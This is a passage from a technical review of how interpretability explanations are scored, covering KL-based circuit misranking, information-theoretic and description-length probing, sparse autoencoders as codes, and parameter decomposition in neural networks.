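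For each task, they computed the KL score F on 100 validation prompts, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. They then measured behaviour, Q, on 100 different test prompts. For most tasks, Q is the share of answers on which the circuit agrees with the full network, mistakes included, when the rest of the network receives resampled activations from three other prompts. A pair of circuits is misranked if the circuit with the worse behaviour, W, gets a better KL score than the circuit with the better behaviour, B:

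Q(B) > Q(W), but F(W) > F(B)

Tied pairs count towards the total but not as misrankings.

The researchers first made candidates by hand, replacing between one component and 75% of the components in each published circuit with the same number from elsewhere in the network. The table gives the share of candidate pairs that the KL score misranked. In Greater-Than, a model must complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. The other two new tasks are completing the documentation of a Python function and predicting the letters of an acronym.

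| Task | Resampled | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

With zeros, the KL score ordered the Greater-Than circuits no better than a coin toss, which would misrank about half the pairs. In the misranked pairs, the circuit with the better score had test performance 25.5 percentage points lower on average.

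Geng and colleagues then compared circuits produced by four automated discovery methods. ACDC removes connections one at a time, EAP and EAP-IG estimate each connection's effect from gradients, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. They ran each method 30 times per task. On the four language-model tasks with resampled activations, the KL score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% of pairs from Edge-SP, 15.9% from EAP, 20.6% from ACDC and 24.4% from EAP-IG. Across all four methods, the rate was 18.0% with resampled activations, 27.6% with means and 41.2% with zeros.

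Under resampling, the median loss from a misranking was 0.67 percentage points, and only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs lost five points or more. On a task with one answer per prompt, 100 prompts with three replacements each give 300 answers, so 0.67 points is a difference of two answers. Some of these misrankings may therefore be sampling error. With zeros, 506 of 2,192 misranked pairs lost at least five points, which is harder to attribute to sampling error.

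Changing the formula did not help much. Under resampling, a score based on differences in logits misranked 16.4% of the same pairs, and one based on differences in probabilities misranked 17.6%.

#### Restoring the original signals

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings partly to what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit still take input from the rest of the network, and when researchers replace that input, the components compute under unusual conditions. One circuit may work better than another under these conditions without being closer to the network's normal mechanism.

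To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs from the discovery experiments. Each pair had a performance gap of at least half a point and was misranked on both the validation and the test prompts. They kept both circuits fixed and restored the original activations on some of the connections outside them. They tried ten sets of connections at each of five sizes and checked successful sets on the test prompts. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one restoration corrected the ranking. In 60 pairs, restoring a set of the smallest size was enough, typically the excluded inputs to a single component.

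These results show that the ranking depends on the context, sometimes on a small part of it. They are weaker evidence that distortion caused the original errors, because the search made up to 50 attempts per pair. If each attempt independently had even a 6% chance of reversing the ranking, 50 attempts would reverse about 95 pairs in 100. The check on new prompts rules out reversals that depend on particular prompts, but a reversal could hold on new prompts even if distortion didn't cause the original error. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how often restoration makes a correct ranking wrong. Geng and colleagues also caution that restored signals may supply information that the circuit could not compute itself, so they treat restoration as a diagnostic, not a new score.

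#### The yardstick

Q is itself a measure of behaviour under resampling, although the word "misranking" implies that it gives the right order. When F also uses resampling, the circuit is run under the same kind of distortion for both measures. They use different prompts, and F compares whole distributions while Q usually compares only the top answer.

That difference can reverse a ranking. Suppose the network prefers "Ann" to "Bob" by 51% to 49% on one prompt and by 95% to 5% on another. Circuit A gives 49% to 51% on the first prompt and matches the network exactly on the second. Circuit B matches exactly on the first and gives 70% to 30% on the second. A has the lower average divergence, 0.0006 bits against 0.145, but B ranks higher on top-answer agreement because it matches the network's top answer on both prompts and A does so on only one. If the aim is to reproduce the network's probabilities,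 A seems to be the better circuit.

When F uses zeros, comparing it with Q means comparing two replacement methods. If those methods test circuits on different tasks, as Miller and colleagues argue, a circuit can do well on one and badly on the other. Researchers who measured Q with zeros might find that resampling misranks circuits, so it is unsurprising that resampling had the lowest rate on all four tasks in the table. Greater-Than has a further complication, because its Q counts any later year as correct, even if the full network would not have chosen it.

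Some independent evidence supports Q. The known mechanisms in the ten artificial networks score between 97.3% and 100%, and performance generally falls as more of a known circuit is swapped out. The Python task is less reassuring, since its published circuit scores only 34% and circuits from Edge-SP average 37%. Geng and colleagues accept that a circuit can match the outputs without recovering the mechanism, so their results concern only behaviour.

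The experiments show that a better KL score does not guarantee better agreement with the network's answers, even between circuits of equal size. They do not establish which circuit contains the true mechanism, or that one replacement method is right. Researchers can guard against this problem by reporting both KL divergence and answer agreement, and by checking whether the circuits rank the same way under a different replacement method. If the ranking changes, they need to decide which task they meant before choosing the better circuit.

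### How much information a layer holds

KL scores compare outputs, but many explanations also include claims about what a layer represents. Researchers often test such claims with a probe, a small model trained to predict a property of the input from the layer's activations. Barez and colleagues recount that between about 2016 and 2019, researchers using probes found many properties that they could read from activations.

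Mutual information gives a natural way to score these claims. For a property T and activations R, it is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the entropy of the property, and H(T | R) is the average uncertainty about it that remains given the activations. Suppose "love" is a noun half the time and a verb the other half, so its part of speech has an entropy of 1 bit. If the best prediction from the activations is 90% certain, 0.469 bits of uncertainty remain, and the mutual information is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

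Researchers do not know the best possible prediction, so they estimate it with a probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) points out that a probe's average code length is H(T | R) plus the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. Subtracting this code length from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. The paper concludes that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, even if it is complex, which contradicted the usual advice to keep probes simple.

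The same reasoning reveals a serious problem with using mutual information as a score. A network computes its activations from the input, so anyone with the input can also compute the activations and make every prediction they allow. A layer therefore cannot hold more information about a property than the input does. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, the theorem that processing data cannot add information about anything else.

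Often a layer does not hold less information than the input sentence either. If every sentence gives different activations, someone with the activations could in principle work out the sentence. Pimentel and colleagues use this to show that the activations of the language model BERT hold exactly as much information about grammar as the original sentence. By the same argument, the activations of a network with random weights would usually hold as much too. Explanations that place the same property in different layers would then get the same mutual information score.

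Pimentel and colleagues therefore measured how much information the sentence around a word adds to the word itself. By their estimates, BERT's activations held more information about part of speech than a word-only control in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, the activations held more in every language, but at most 12% more. These figures are much better evidence of how much context helps with each task, which is a fact about language, than of how BERT works.

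A layer can also contain information that the network doesn't use. Suppose a layer in the adding network described earlier stores all three input numbers. A probe on that layer could predict both the sum of the first two and the sum of the last two, so mutual information would support both explanations equally. The interchange intervention could still distinguish them. *What do your logits know?* (2026) also distinguishes between information that is available and information that is causally used. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites work by Ravichander and colleagues, who found high probe accuracy for properties that a model did not need for its task, and by Elazar and colleagues, who removed information to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

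### Information that a limited reader can use

Mutual information assumes a reader who can carry out any computation. An encrypted message holds a great deal of information for such a reader, but almost none for someone without the key or the time to break the code. Xu and colleagues built this limit into the measure in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). They restrict the reader to a chosen family of predictors, V, and define usable information as

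I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y) is the shortest average code length for Y that any predictor in V can achieve without X, and H_V(Y | X) is the shortest that any can achieve with X. When V contains every possible predictor, the difference H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X) equals ordinary mutual information.

XOR illustrates the difference between mutual information and usable information. Let X be two random bits and Y their XOR. X determines Y completely, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But a linear predictor given the two bits can do no better than guessing, so its usable information is zero. If a layer then computes XOR and stores the answer in one neuron, a linear predictor can obtain the full bit from that layer. Usable information therefore rises where the network does the computation, which an explanation of the network needs to capture.

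This does not break the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that processing creates no new information but can make existing information easier to use. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives decryption as an example. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can hold much information in total but little that is usable, if it encodes the property in a highly nonlinear form.

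Usable information can therefore rank explanations that mutual information leaves tied, but the ranking depends on the reader. A linear reader favours explanations in which layers store properties linearly, while a very flexible reader leaves the explanations tied again. A sensible choice is a reader about as powerful as the layers that follow, since information that only a stronger reader could extract is unlikely to affect the output. Even then, the score only measures what later layers could use, so an intervention is needed to show whether they use it.

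### Charging for the probe's effort

Description-length probing allows a flexible probe but penalizes the effort needed to extract information from a model's activations. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the correct label for each one. She must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. A probe helps her compress the labels, but Bob does not have the trained probe, so the message length must also account for it in some way.

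A variational code pays for the probe directly. Its length is

KL(β‖α) + average bits for the labels

where α is a distribution over the probe's weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and β is the distribution after training. A weight that makes no difference to the predictions can keep its original distribution and costs nothing. A weight that must take a precise value costs more.

An online code, another name for the prequential code described earlier, pays through learning. Alice sends the first small block of labels without any model. Both of them train the same probe on that block, and she uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until she has sent all the labels. With K possible labels and t₁ labels in the first block, the length is

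t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(next block)

where p_i is the probe trained on the first i blocks. If the activations have a clear structure, the probe learns it from a few examples and later blocks are cheap.

Voita and Titov tested both codes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. Their probes predicted the part of speech of about 950,000 words, with 45 possible labels. They compared this with a control task devised by Hewitt and Liang, which gives each distinct word the same random part of speech everywhere it appears. A probe can succeed on the control task only by memorizing words. Each cell in the table gives the result for the real task first and the control task second.

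| Layer | Accuracy | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

The most important row is layer 0, where the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones. This layer represents each word without its context, so it is well suited to memorizing words. Unlike accuracy, both codes indicated that the layer represents the real labels better, because memorizing the random ones required a much more complicated probe or many more examples.

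Code length was also more stable than accuracy. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on layer 0. Accuracy favoured the wrong task in eight of them, while code length favoured the right one in all ten. On the real task, changing the random seed could reverse which of layers 1 and 2 had the higher accuracy, but the gap between their code lengths stayed large.

They also replaced the weights above layer 0 with random ones. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, accuracy at layer 1 fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the online code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. The online and variational codes sometimes gave different results. On coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing), the variational code for layer 2 was slightly shorter with random weights (54.3 kilobits against 56.8), while the online code was clearly shorter with trained ones (55 against 65).

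Researchers still choose between variational and online codes, but published findings differ on how much tighter online codes are. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) repeats Blier and Ollivier's finding that variational codes often give loose bounds and that online codes are much tighter. Voita and Titov mostly found close agreement between the two codes, and suggested that the earlier result came from the particular variational method used. The online code is the better default, partly because it is easier to run, needing only an ordinary probe trained several times.

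Code length repairs the problem of the overpowered probe, but it leaves open how much of the score comes from the text itself.

### Floors and ceilings for probes

Later researchers took up the role of the text. Hewitt and colleagues proposed conditional probing in 2021, which measures what a representation adds to a baseline. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, adds an upper limit. The floor is the score that simple features of the input can reach, and the ceiling is the score that the full input could support. A normalized score gives the fraction of the gap that the probe recovers:

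U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg applied this to published probes of Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Players place black and white discs, and a move can flip the opponent's discs to the other colour. A floor based on who placed each disc, ignoring all flips, predicted the state of a square with 80% accuracy. A linear probe for black, white or empty reached only 74%, so it gives no evidence that the network tracks flips. A linear probe for "mine", "theirs" or empty reached 99%, against a floor of 81%. Only the second probe gives good evidence that the network represents the flips in linear form, although both sets of labels describe the same board.

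The method also gave different results for two claims about language models. Probes for whether a statement is true score well on comparisons of numbers, but simple features of the wording also reach 97% to 99% there. When researchers trained the probes on those comparisons and tested them on Spanish–English translations, the probes reached 97% while the wording features scored at chance. Probes for a user's age, gender, education and economic status scored between 94% and 98%, but a classifier that saw only the conversation scored between 92% and 98%. The conversations were role-played to reveal these attributes, so the scores don't show whether the model represents them.

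The ceiling matters when the data change. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of simulated studies, then tested them on noisier data. A probe for one internal quantity explained 64% of its variance on the original data and 40% on the new data. But the ceiling had also fallen, from 82% to 47%, and the share of the gap that the probe recovered rose slightly, from 78% to 82%. The probe explained less variance because the new data contained less information about the quantity, not because the network had become worse at representing it.

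Normalized scores still depend on which features researchers choose for the floor, and a floor that is too weak inflates the probe's score. Garg recommends choosing the features before looking at the probe scores and reporting several floors when no choice is obvious.

### The information bottleneck for circuits

Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, use mutual information to find circuits instead of testing layers. Their method adds noise throughout the network and learns where noise does the least harm. It builds on the information bottleneck, a principle for finding a representation that keeps what is relevant to a target and discards the rest. For a network G, its output Y and a circuit C, the objective is to minimize

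−I(Y; C) + β I(G; C)

The first term rewards a circuit for being informative about the output. The second penalizes it for taking information from the network, and β sets the size of the penalty.

Each component gets a weight λ between 0 and 1. During training, the method replaces the component's activation h with

ĥ = λh + (1 − λ)ε

where ε is random noise with the same mean μ and standard deviation σ as the component's normal activations. At λ = 1 the signal passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 only noise remains. Another version gives a weight to each connection. The method adjusts all the weights together, so it can take account of components that matter only in combination.

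Neither mutual information term is practical to compute, so Bian and colleagues replace each with a bound. For the first, they use the KL divergence between the outputs of the full network and the noisy one. Reducing this divergence raises a lower bound on I(Y; C). For the second, they use the divergence between the distribution of the noisy activations and that of pure noise, which is an upper bound on I(G; C). For a single activation value, it is

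cost = −ln(1 − λ) + [(1 − λ)² − 1]/2 + λ²(h − μ)²/(2σ²)

in nats. (The simplified total in the main text of the paper takes the logarithm of a negative number, so this version from the appendix is the one to use.)

The upper bound on the average information that gets through is zero at λ = 0, 0.64 bits at λ = 0.5 and 3.19 bits at λ = 0.9, and it grows without limit as λ approaches 1. If the activation follows a normal distribution, the exact amounts are 0.50 bits at λ = 0.5 and 3.18 bits at λ = 0.9, so the bound is close when there is little noise and looser when there is more. Because a perfectly clean signal would require infinitely many bits, every component carries at least a little noise, and the method uses its limited bits where noise would most disturb the output.

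After training, the researchers keep the components or connections with the highest weights, up to a chosen number. They then test the circuit in the usual way, replacing all other activations with ones from altered prompts. The method requires designing such prompts only for the test. Because the search uses noise as the replacement instead, the circuit that performs best with noise may not score best on the test.

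The method had mixed results when selecting components and better results when selecting connections. On indirect object identification in GPT-2, it matched the published circuit more closely than other methods. It also preserved a larger preference for the right name when the circuit was small, but other methods did better with more than 90 components. On Greater-Than, it matched the published circuit less closely than ACDC. It was also less faithful than ACDC with few components and about as faithful with more than 70. When it selected connections, it had lower KL divergence than ACDC and EAP on both tasks. Bian and colleagues suggest that Greater-Than is harder for the method because many years are correct.

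On indirect object identification, training without the information penalty made the match with the published circuit slightly worse, while training without the KL term made it much worse. Most of the method's success on this task therefore came from fitting the outputs. Raising the penalty gave sparser circuits with higher divergence, and researchers have to choose the balance between sparsity and divergence themselves.

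The objective adds a measure of misfit to a penalty, in bits or nats, on the information that flows through the components during a run. It resembles a two-part description length, but the penalty in a two-part description length would count the bits needed to state which components belong to the circuit and what they do.

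## Measuring how long an explanation is

The network itself, or a neuron-by-neuron account of its calculations, fits as well as any explanation can. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) describes such an account as accurate but unnecessarily long.

Statisticians usually penalize complexity to prevent overfitting, and they can often drop the penalty if they test on new data. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, for example, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) restricted a sparse autoencoder to a pool of features and used it to derive an upper bound on a language model's loss on new text. One version of the bound adds a penalty for the number of pools they could have chosen, but they point out that ordinary testing doesn't require it, because they chose the pool on separate data. New data cannot replace the penalty when an explanation is compared with the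 network itself, because the network also predicts its own behaviour perfectly on new inputs. Here we penalize length to find an explanation that a person can understand.

### Sparse autoencoders as codes

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, worked out such a penalty for sparse autoencoders. They imagine sending a network's activations to a friend, within some agreed error. For each token (a word or word fragment), the sender first lists the active features and their strengths. The sender then transmits the decoder, the half of the autoencoder that turns features back into activations. The friend needs the decoder only once, so with enough text almost all the bits go on the lists. The length of each list is at most about

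L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

where L₀ is the number of active features, B is the number of bits for each strength, and D is the number of features in the dictionary. A larger dictionary usually allows fewer active features at the same error, but each feature then takes more bits to name.

Ayonrinde and colleagues applied this to one layer of GPT-2, using 7 bits for each strength. They compared an autoencoder with two extremes. One is to send the 768 raw activations. The other is a one-hot code, which has a dictionary entry for every possible 128-token text, so the sender names just one entry.

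| Code | Numbers sent per token | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One-hot code | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |
| Raw activations | 768 | none | 5,376 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the one-hot code. That is 7 times 1,999, where 1,999 is the number of bits needed to name one entry. But the formula adds these two numbers, which gives 2,006 bits. With the corrected figure, the autoencoder still has the shortest code, but the one-hot code is shorter than the code for the raw activations instead of being the longest.

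The autoencoder's lead is less secure than it looks in the table. Its code captures only 93% of the variance in the activations, while the other two codes lose nothing. If each strength took more than about 16 bits, the one-hot code would be shorter. The best argument against the one-hot code is the size of its decoder, which the comparison leaves out. The autoencoder's decoder contains 19.2 million numbers. If each takes 16 bits, the saving over raw activations would offset the decoder's size after about 77,000 tokens. The one-hot decoder would need about 10⁶⁰² entries, too many for any amount of text to offset.

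Ayonrinde and colleagues made a fairer comparison on images of handwritten digits. They trained autoencoders with different dictionary sizes and numbers of active features, all to the same reconstruction error. They rounded the feature strengths as coarsely as that error allowed, to about 5 bits each, and computed each code length from how often each feature took each value. Autoencoders with many active features used most of their bits on strengths, and their features were small fragments of digits. Those with very few active features needed large dictionaries and used more bits to identify the active features. Their features looked like whole digits from the dataset. The shortest code came from an autoencoder between these extremes, whose features resembled pen strokes that several digits share.

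The result is encouraging because strokes are a natural way to describe a digit, but it depends on the researchers' impression of features from one simple dataset. Synthetic data allow a firmer check because researchers know how many features they put in. Ayonrinde and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment of this kind by Bricken and colleagues, in which a measure of entropy showed a "bounce" at dictionary sizes with the correct number of features.

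### When one feature becomes several

In language models, autoencoders with larger dictionaries often replace a general feature with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Some splits reveal a real distinction, but others only take up dictionary entries, as when an autoencoder learns dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts. Sparsity can improve in either case, so it doesn't reliably show whether a split is useful.

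Suppose A and B are each present on 10% of inputs. An autoencoder can learn one feature for A and one for B, or three features that never overlap: A without B, B without A, and both together. The two versions reconstruct the activations equally well. If each feature is either on or off, its average code length is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with the same frequency.

| | Two separate features | Three split features |
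|---|---|---|
| A and B independent: active features per input | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| A and B independent: bits per input | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| Both present on 8% of inputs: active features per input | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Both present on 8% of inputs: bits per input | 0.938 | 0.685 |

Splitting gives fewer active features in both cases, but it shortens the code only in the second, where the combination is common enough to justify its own feature. In this example, splitting starts to shorten the code when A and B occur together on about 2.5% of inputs, compared with 1% if they were independent.

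This result depends on encoding each feature separately. A sender could instead use one code for the four possible combinations of A and B. That would take 0.938 bits when they are independent and 0.680 bits when they occur together 8% of the time, whichever set of features the autoencoder had learned, so the activations alone give no reason to prefer one set. The preference comes from what Ayonrinde and colleagues call independent additivity, the requirement that people be able to understand each feature without knowing which others are active. They justify it by the limits of human memory, since nobody can keep track of all the combinations of thousands of features. This is a good reason to encode features separately, but it makes the score partly depend on how people understand explanations.

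Arranging features in a hierarchy can shorten the code further. Suppose 20% of inputs concern animals, and a quarter of those concern birds. With one feature for birds and another for all other animals, the code takes 0.896 bits per input. With a general animal feature, and a bird feature that the sender mentions only when the animal feature is active, it takes 0.884 bits. The hierarchy has more active features on average, 0.25 per input instead of 0.20, so researchers who selected for sparsity would reject it.

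### Counting the parts of a network's weights

Activations are the results of a network's calculations. To describe the calculations themselves, Braun and colleagues measured the description length of the weights in use. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, writes the weights as a sum of components. Together the components should equal the original weights, each input should need as few of them as possible, and each should be as simple as possible. The description length for one input is

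Σ (α × rank + log₂ C)

summed over the components active on that input. C is the total number of components, so log₂ C bits are enough to name one. The rank is the number of elementary pieces in a component, where an elementary piece reads from one direction in the activations and writes to one direction. The remaining term, α, is the number of bits used to state how strongly each piece acts. As with the autoencoder, the formula leaves out the one-time cost of stating the components.

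The choice of α determines how finely the method divides the network. Suppose there are 1,024 components, so naming one takes 10 bits, and two elementary pieces are active equally often. Merging them saves 10 bits whenever both are active, because only one name is needed, but adds α bits whenever only one is active. At α = 8, merging shortens the description if more than 62% of the inputs that use one piece also use the other. The threshold is 29% at α = 2 and 86% at α = 32. Braun and colleagues note that at α = 0, all the components merge back into the original network.

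Gradient training cannot minimize this length directly, because ranks and the number of active components change in whole-number steps. Braun and colleagues therefore minimized smooth substitutes, so the decomposition they found is not necessarily the shortest.

#### Known mechanisms in toy networks

Braun and colleagues tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One network stores 40 features in 10 dimensions, and the mechanism for each feature is a column of the weight matrix. The method found components that pointed in almost the same directions as the columns (an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means identical directions) but were on average 6.5% shorter than the columns.

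Another network computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. The method found a component for each function, although some components also partly computed a second function. This was more common when the researchers split the 50 neurons across two layers. They also tested the method on a network whose weights they had set by hand. Small changes to the method's settings gave very different results on that network, and the researchers describe the decomposition they present as cherry-picked.

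Later work made the test with 100 functions weaker evidence that the method can separate functions that share neurons. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) reports a finding by Bhagat and colleagues that the network did not share neurons to compute more functions than it had neurons. A connection that bypasses the neurons had in effect mixed the inputs into one another's targets, which explained why the network did better than one that ignored half the functions. Braun and colleagues had left open whether the network shared its neurons, and their components may still match real parts of it.

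Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim penalized large errors more heavily to train a new version that does appear to share its neurons. They plan to use it to test parameter decomposition. Their explanation of this network shows how much a good explanation can shorten a description. The network's 10,000 weights take 160,000 bits to write out at 16 bits each. Each function uses a particular set of five to seven neurons. Given these sets, three numbers specify a simplified network with 1.13 times the original's loss. Stating the 100 sets takes roughly 2,300 bits, and the three numbers add 48.

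A hand-designed collection of sets did about as well, with 1.12 times the original loss, so most of the 2,300 bits are unnecessary for explaining how such a network can perform this well. Researchers still need them to explain which neurons this particular network uses. The right length for an explanation therefore depends on which of the two they want to explain.

#### From toy networks to a language model

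*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reports that the attribution-based method recovers the right mechanisms only within a very narrow range of settings. One difficulty is that researchers have to guess in advance how many components each input uses. The paper's replacement method divides every weight matrix into elementary pieces and learns to predict which pieces each input needs. During training, it removes random amounts of the other pieces and checks that the output stays the same. The paper reports that the new method recovered the mechanisms in all the kinds of toy network that Braun and colleagues had trained, and in two harder ones.

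*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* extends the approach to a language model with 67 million parameters. Besides random removals, its method searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage. The paper explains the need for strict tests with the example of a decomposition that has a separate component for every training input, designed only to give the right output on that input. Each input would need only one component and the fit would be perfect, but the components would form a lookup table unrelated to the network's calculations. Testing removals in any combination would expose this, because leaving in components made for other inputs would disturb the output.

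The researchers divided the model's 24 weight matrices into 38,912 elementary pieces, and about 10,000 of these remained in use after training. An average token needed 205 pieces, which take about 2,700 bits to name. When they kept only the pieces that their method identified as important, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The original model had reached a loss in that range after 8% to 12% of its training.

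The decomposition was only moderately robust to removals chosen to do damage. After 20 steps of searching for the most damaging combination, the KL divergence from the original outputs was 0.83, but after 320 steps it was 40.2. The paper argues that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because a long search can add up tiny effects from many unused pieces. These figures measure length and fit, but they cannot confirm that the method found the right parts, because nobody knows this model's true mechanisms. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that such demonstrations reach only about 100 million parameters, ten to a thousand times fewer than the Gemma 2 models for which researchers have released collections of sparse autoencoders.

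Rank is also an imperfect measure of simplicity, because one elementary piece can do two unrelated jobs on different inputs. Splitting that piece in two would not reduce the number of active pieces, so a penalty on that number does not encourage the split. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* adds a penalty based on how precisely each piece's weights must be specified. A rounding error in the weights affects every input that uses the piece, so frequently used pieces need more precise weights to keep the total error the same. If the effect grows with the square of the rounding error, a piece needs one more bit per weight each time its use increases fourfold. Two pieces with one job each therefore get a smaller penalty than one piece that does both. The researchers found this penalty largely by trial and error, and they say that how to measure a piece's simplicity in a principled way remains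 an open problem.

### Adding the cost of interpretation

A short description can still be hard to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a zip file, which is shorter than the original file but not obviously any easier to understand. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, therefore add a separate cost for interpretation. They treat a network as a set of parts connected by wires and define its compositional description length as

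L = L(wiring) + Σ L(part) + L(interpretation)

The representation cost is the number of bits needed to state what each part computes and how the parts connect. The interpretation cost is the number of bits needed to state how the parts translate into human terms.

Gauderis and colleagues prove that this total is an upper bound on the length of the explanation. Someone with the parts and the wiring can reassemble the network, then use the translation method to work out the explanation, so the explanation cannot need more bits than these three together. But rankings based on upper bounds can be wrong, because the explanation with the higher bound may have the shorter minimal description.

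They also treat fit differently from an ordinary two-part code. Since researchers can compute a network's behaviour exactly, they can set a maximum error and choose the shortest explanation that stays within it. A longer explanation then can't win simply because researchers include more test runs. But researchers still have to choose the maximum error, and a stricter limit generally requires a longer explanation.

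The paper illustrates representation length with a small linear classifier that identifies an animal and its colour from 64 input features. In this example, each number counts as 8 bits and each part or wire as 16.

| Description of the classifier | Parts and wires | Numbers | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One undivided matrix | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Animal and colour paths that share a step | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
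| Separate animal and colour paths | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

Under Gauderis and colleagues' parsimony criterion, a new division of the network is an improvement only if it saves at least as many bits of representation as it adds in interpretation. Separating the two paths saves 80 bits, so the new parts may take up to 80 more bits to interpret. Gauderis and colleagues argue that the separated paths take no more bits to interpret, but they do not calculate the number.

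Because every step is linear, multiplying the two steps that identify the animal into one matrix shortens the description further, to 1,136 bits. This version gives the same outputs but omits a step that the network carries out. Gauderis and colleagues require an explanation to contain enough detail to reconstruct every part it explains, which would prevent this omission. Without such a requirement, minimizing length can remove the mechanism that researchers want to understand.

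The interpretation cost is hard to measure because it depends on the reader. Gauderis and colleagues show that researchers don't need to measure it if they use a code that always gives shorter lengths to representations that are easier to interpret. Every change that shortens the representation then meets the parsimony criterion. This is close to assuming the conclusion, because the hard part is finding such a code. The paper's suggestions include codes that favour sparse, low-dimensional or hierarchical representations.

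The hope that such codes exist rests on a conjecture by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, the principle of explanatory optimism, which holds that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalize. Gauderis and colleagues cite the success of compression-based methods in support, but stress that their theorems don't depend on the conjecture. They also note that the conjecture could fail, because a change might shorten the representation by replacing parts that correspond linearly to human concepts with nonlinear ones that are harder to interpret. The paper contains no experiment that ranks rival explanations, so it remains untested whether explanations that people understand better get better scores.

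### When the choice of code decides the ranking

In the classifier example from Gauderis and colleagues, the separate paths have a shorter description than the undivided matrix when each part or wire takes 16 bits, but a longer one if each takes more than about 75. The number of bits per part or wire can therefore change which description is shorter, which Gauderis and colleagues say matters more than the exact numbers of bits.

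The standard reply, from algorithmic information theory, is that any two general-purpose programming languages give the same shortest lengths up to a constant, because a program in one language can include a translator for the other. The constant hardly matters for very long descriptions, but it matters a great deal when two explanations differ by 80 bits, since a translator can easily take thousands of bits.

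A more useful defence is to look for rankings that stay the same when the code changes. The classifier with separate paths has fewer parts, wires and numbers than the version with a shared step, so its description is shorter however many bits researchers assign to each. Its ranking against the undivided matrix can depend on the code, because separating the paths reduces the numbers but adds parts and wires.

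*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies a similar check when comparing its method with transcoders, which imitate a network's layers using sparse features. The researchers counted active pieces per matrix, active pieces per layer and total active weights. Their method gave the better trade-off between sparsity and loss on all three measures. This advantage disappeared when they trained the methods for matching objectives, so it may have come more from the training objective than from the way the method divides the network.

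### Paying for the mapping

If a score counts only the algorithm's bits, a very flexible mapping of the kind Sutter and colleagues studied could account for most of the match between the algorithm and the network without adding to the explanation's measured length. Gauderis and colleagues include the mapping in the interpretation cost, but they note that researchers have studied this cost much less than the representation cost.

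Counting the bits needed to describe the mapping would favor small mappings, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose researchers record the yes-or-no results of 10,000 interventions. A perfect explanation can save at most 10,000 bits compared with guessing. A linear mapping that reads one value from 768 activations has 768 adjustable numbers. At ½ log₂ 10,000, or about 6.6 bits, per number, describing the mapping takes about 5,100 bits, so it can be worth including. A neural network with a million weights would take about 6.6 million bits at the same rate, far more than it could save.

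Like the BIC, this calculation overestimates the description length of a neural network because it counts weights. The online code that Voita and Titov used for probes would be fairer. If the network under study already computes the value, the mapping should need only a few examples to predict well, but if the network has random weights, the mapping has to learn the task from scratch, which makes the code longer.

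Counting the mapping toward an explanation's length, rather than allowing only linear mappings, means that enough evidence can still justify a nonlinear one. This does favour linear explanations when evidence is scarce, so researchers who suspect that a network stores information nonlinearly need more interventions before they can trust the ranking of explanations.

### Short descriptions that take too long to unpack

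Standard description length assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, which is a problem for measuring explanations. For example, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a 50-neuron network on randomly generated inputs, so the training script and its random seed should reproduce all 10,000 weights on the same hardware and software. A two-kilobyte script takes 16,000 bits, a tenth of the length of the weights. This description would be short and exact, but a reader would have to repeat 100,000 training steps to get the same unexplained weights.

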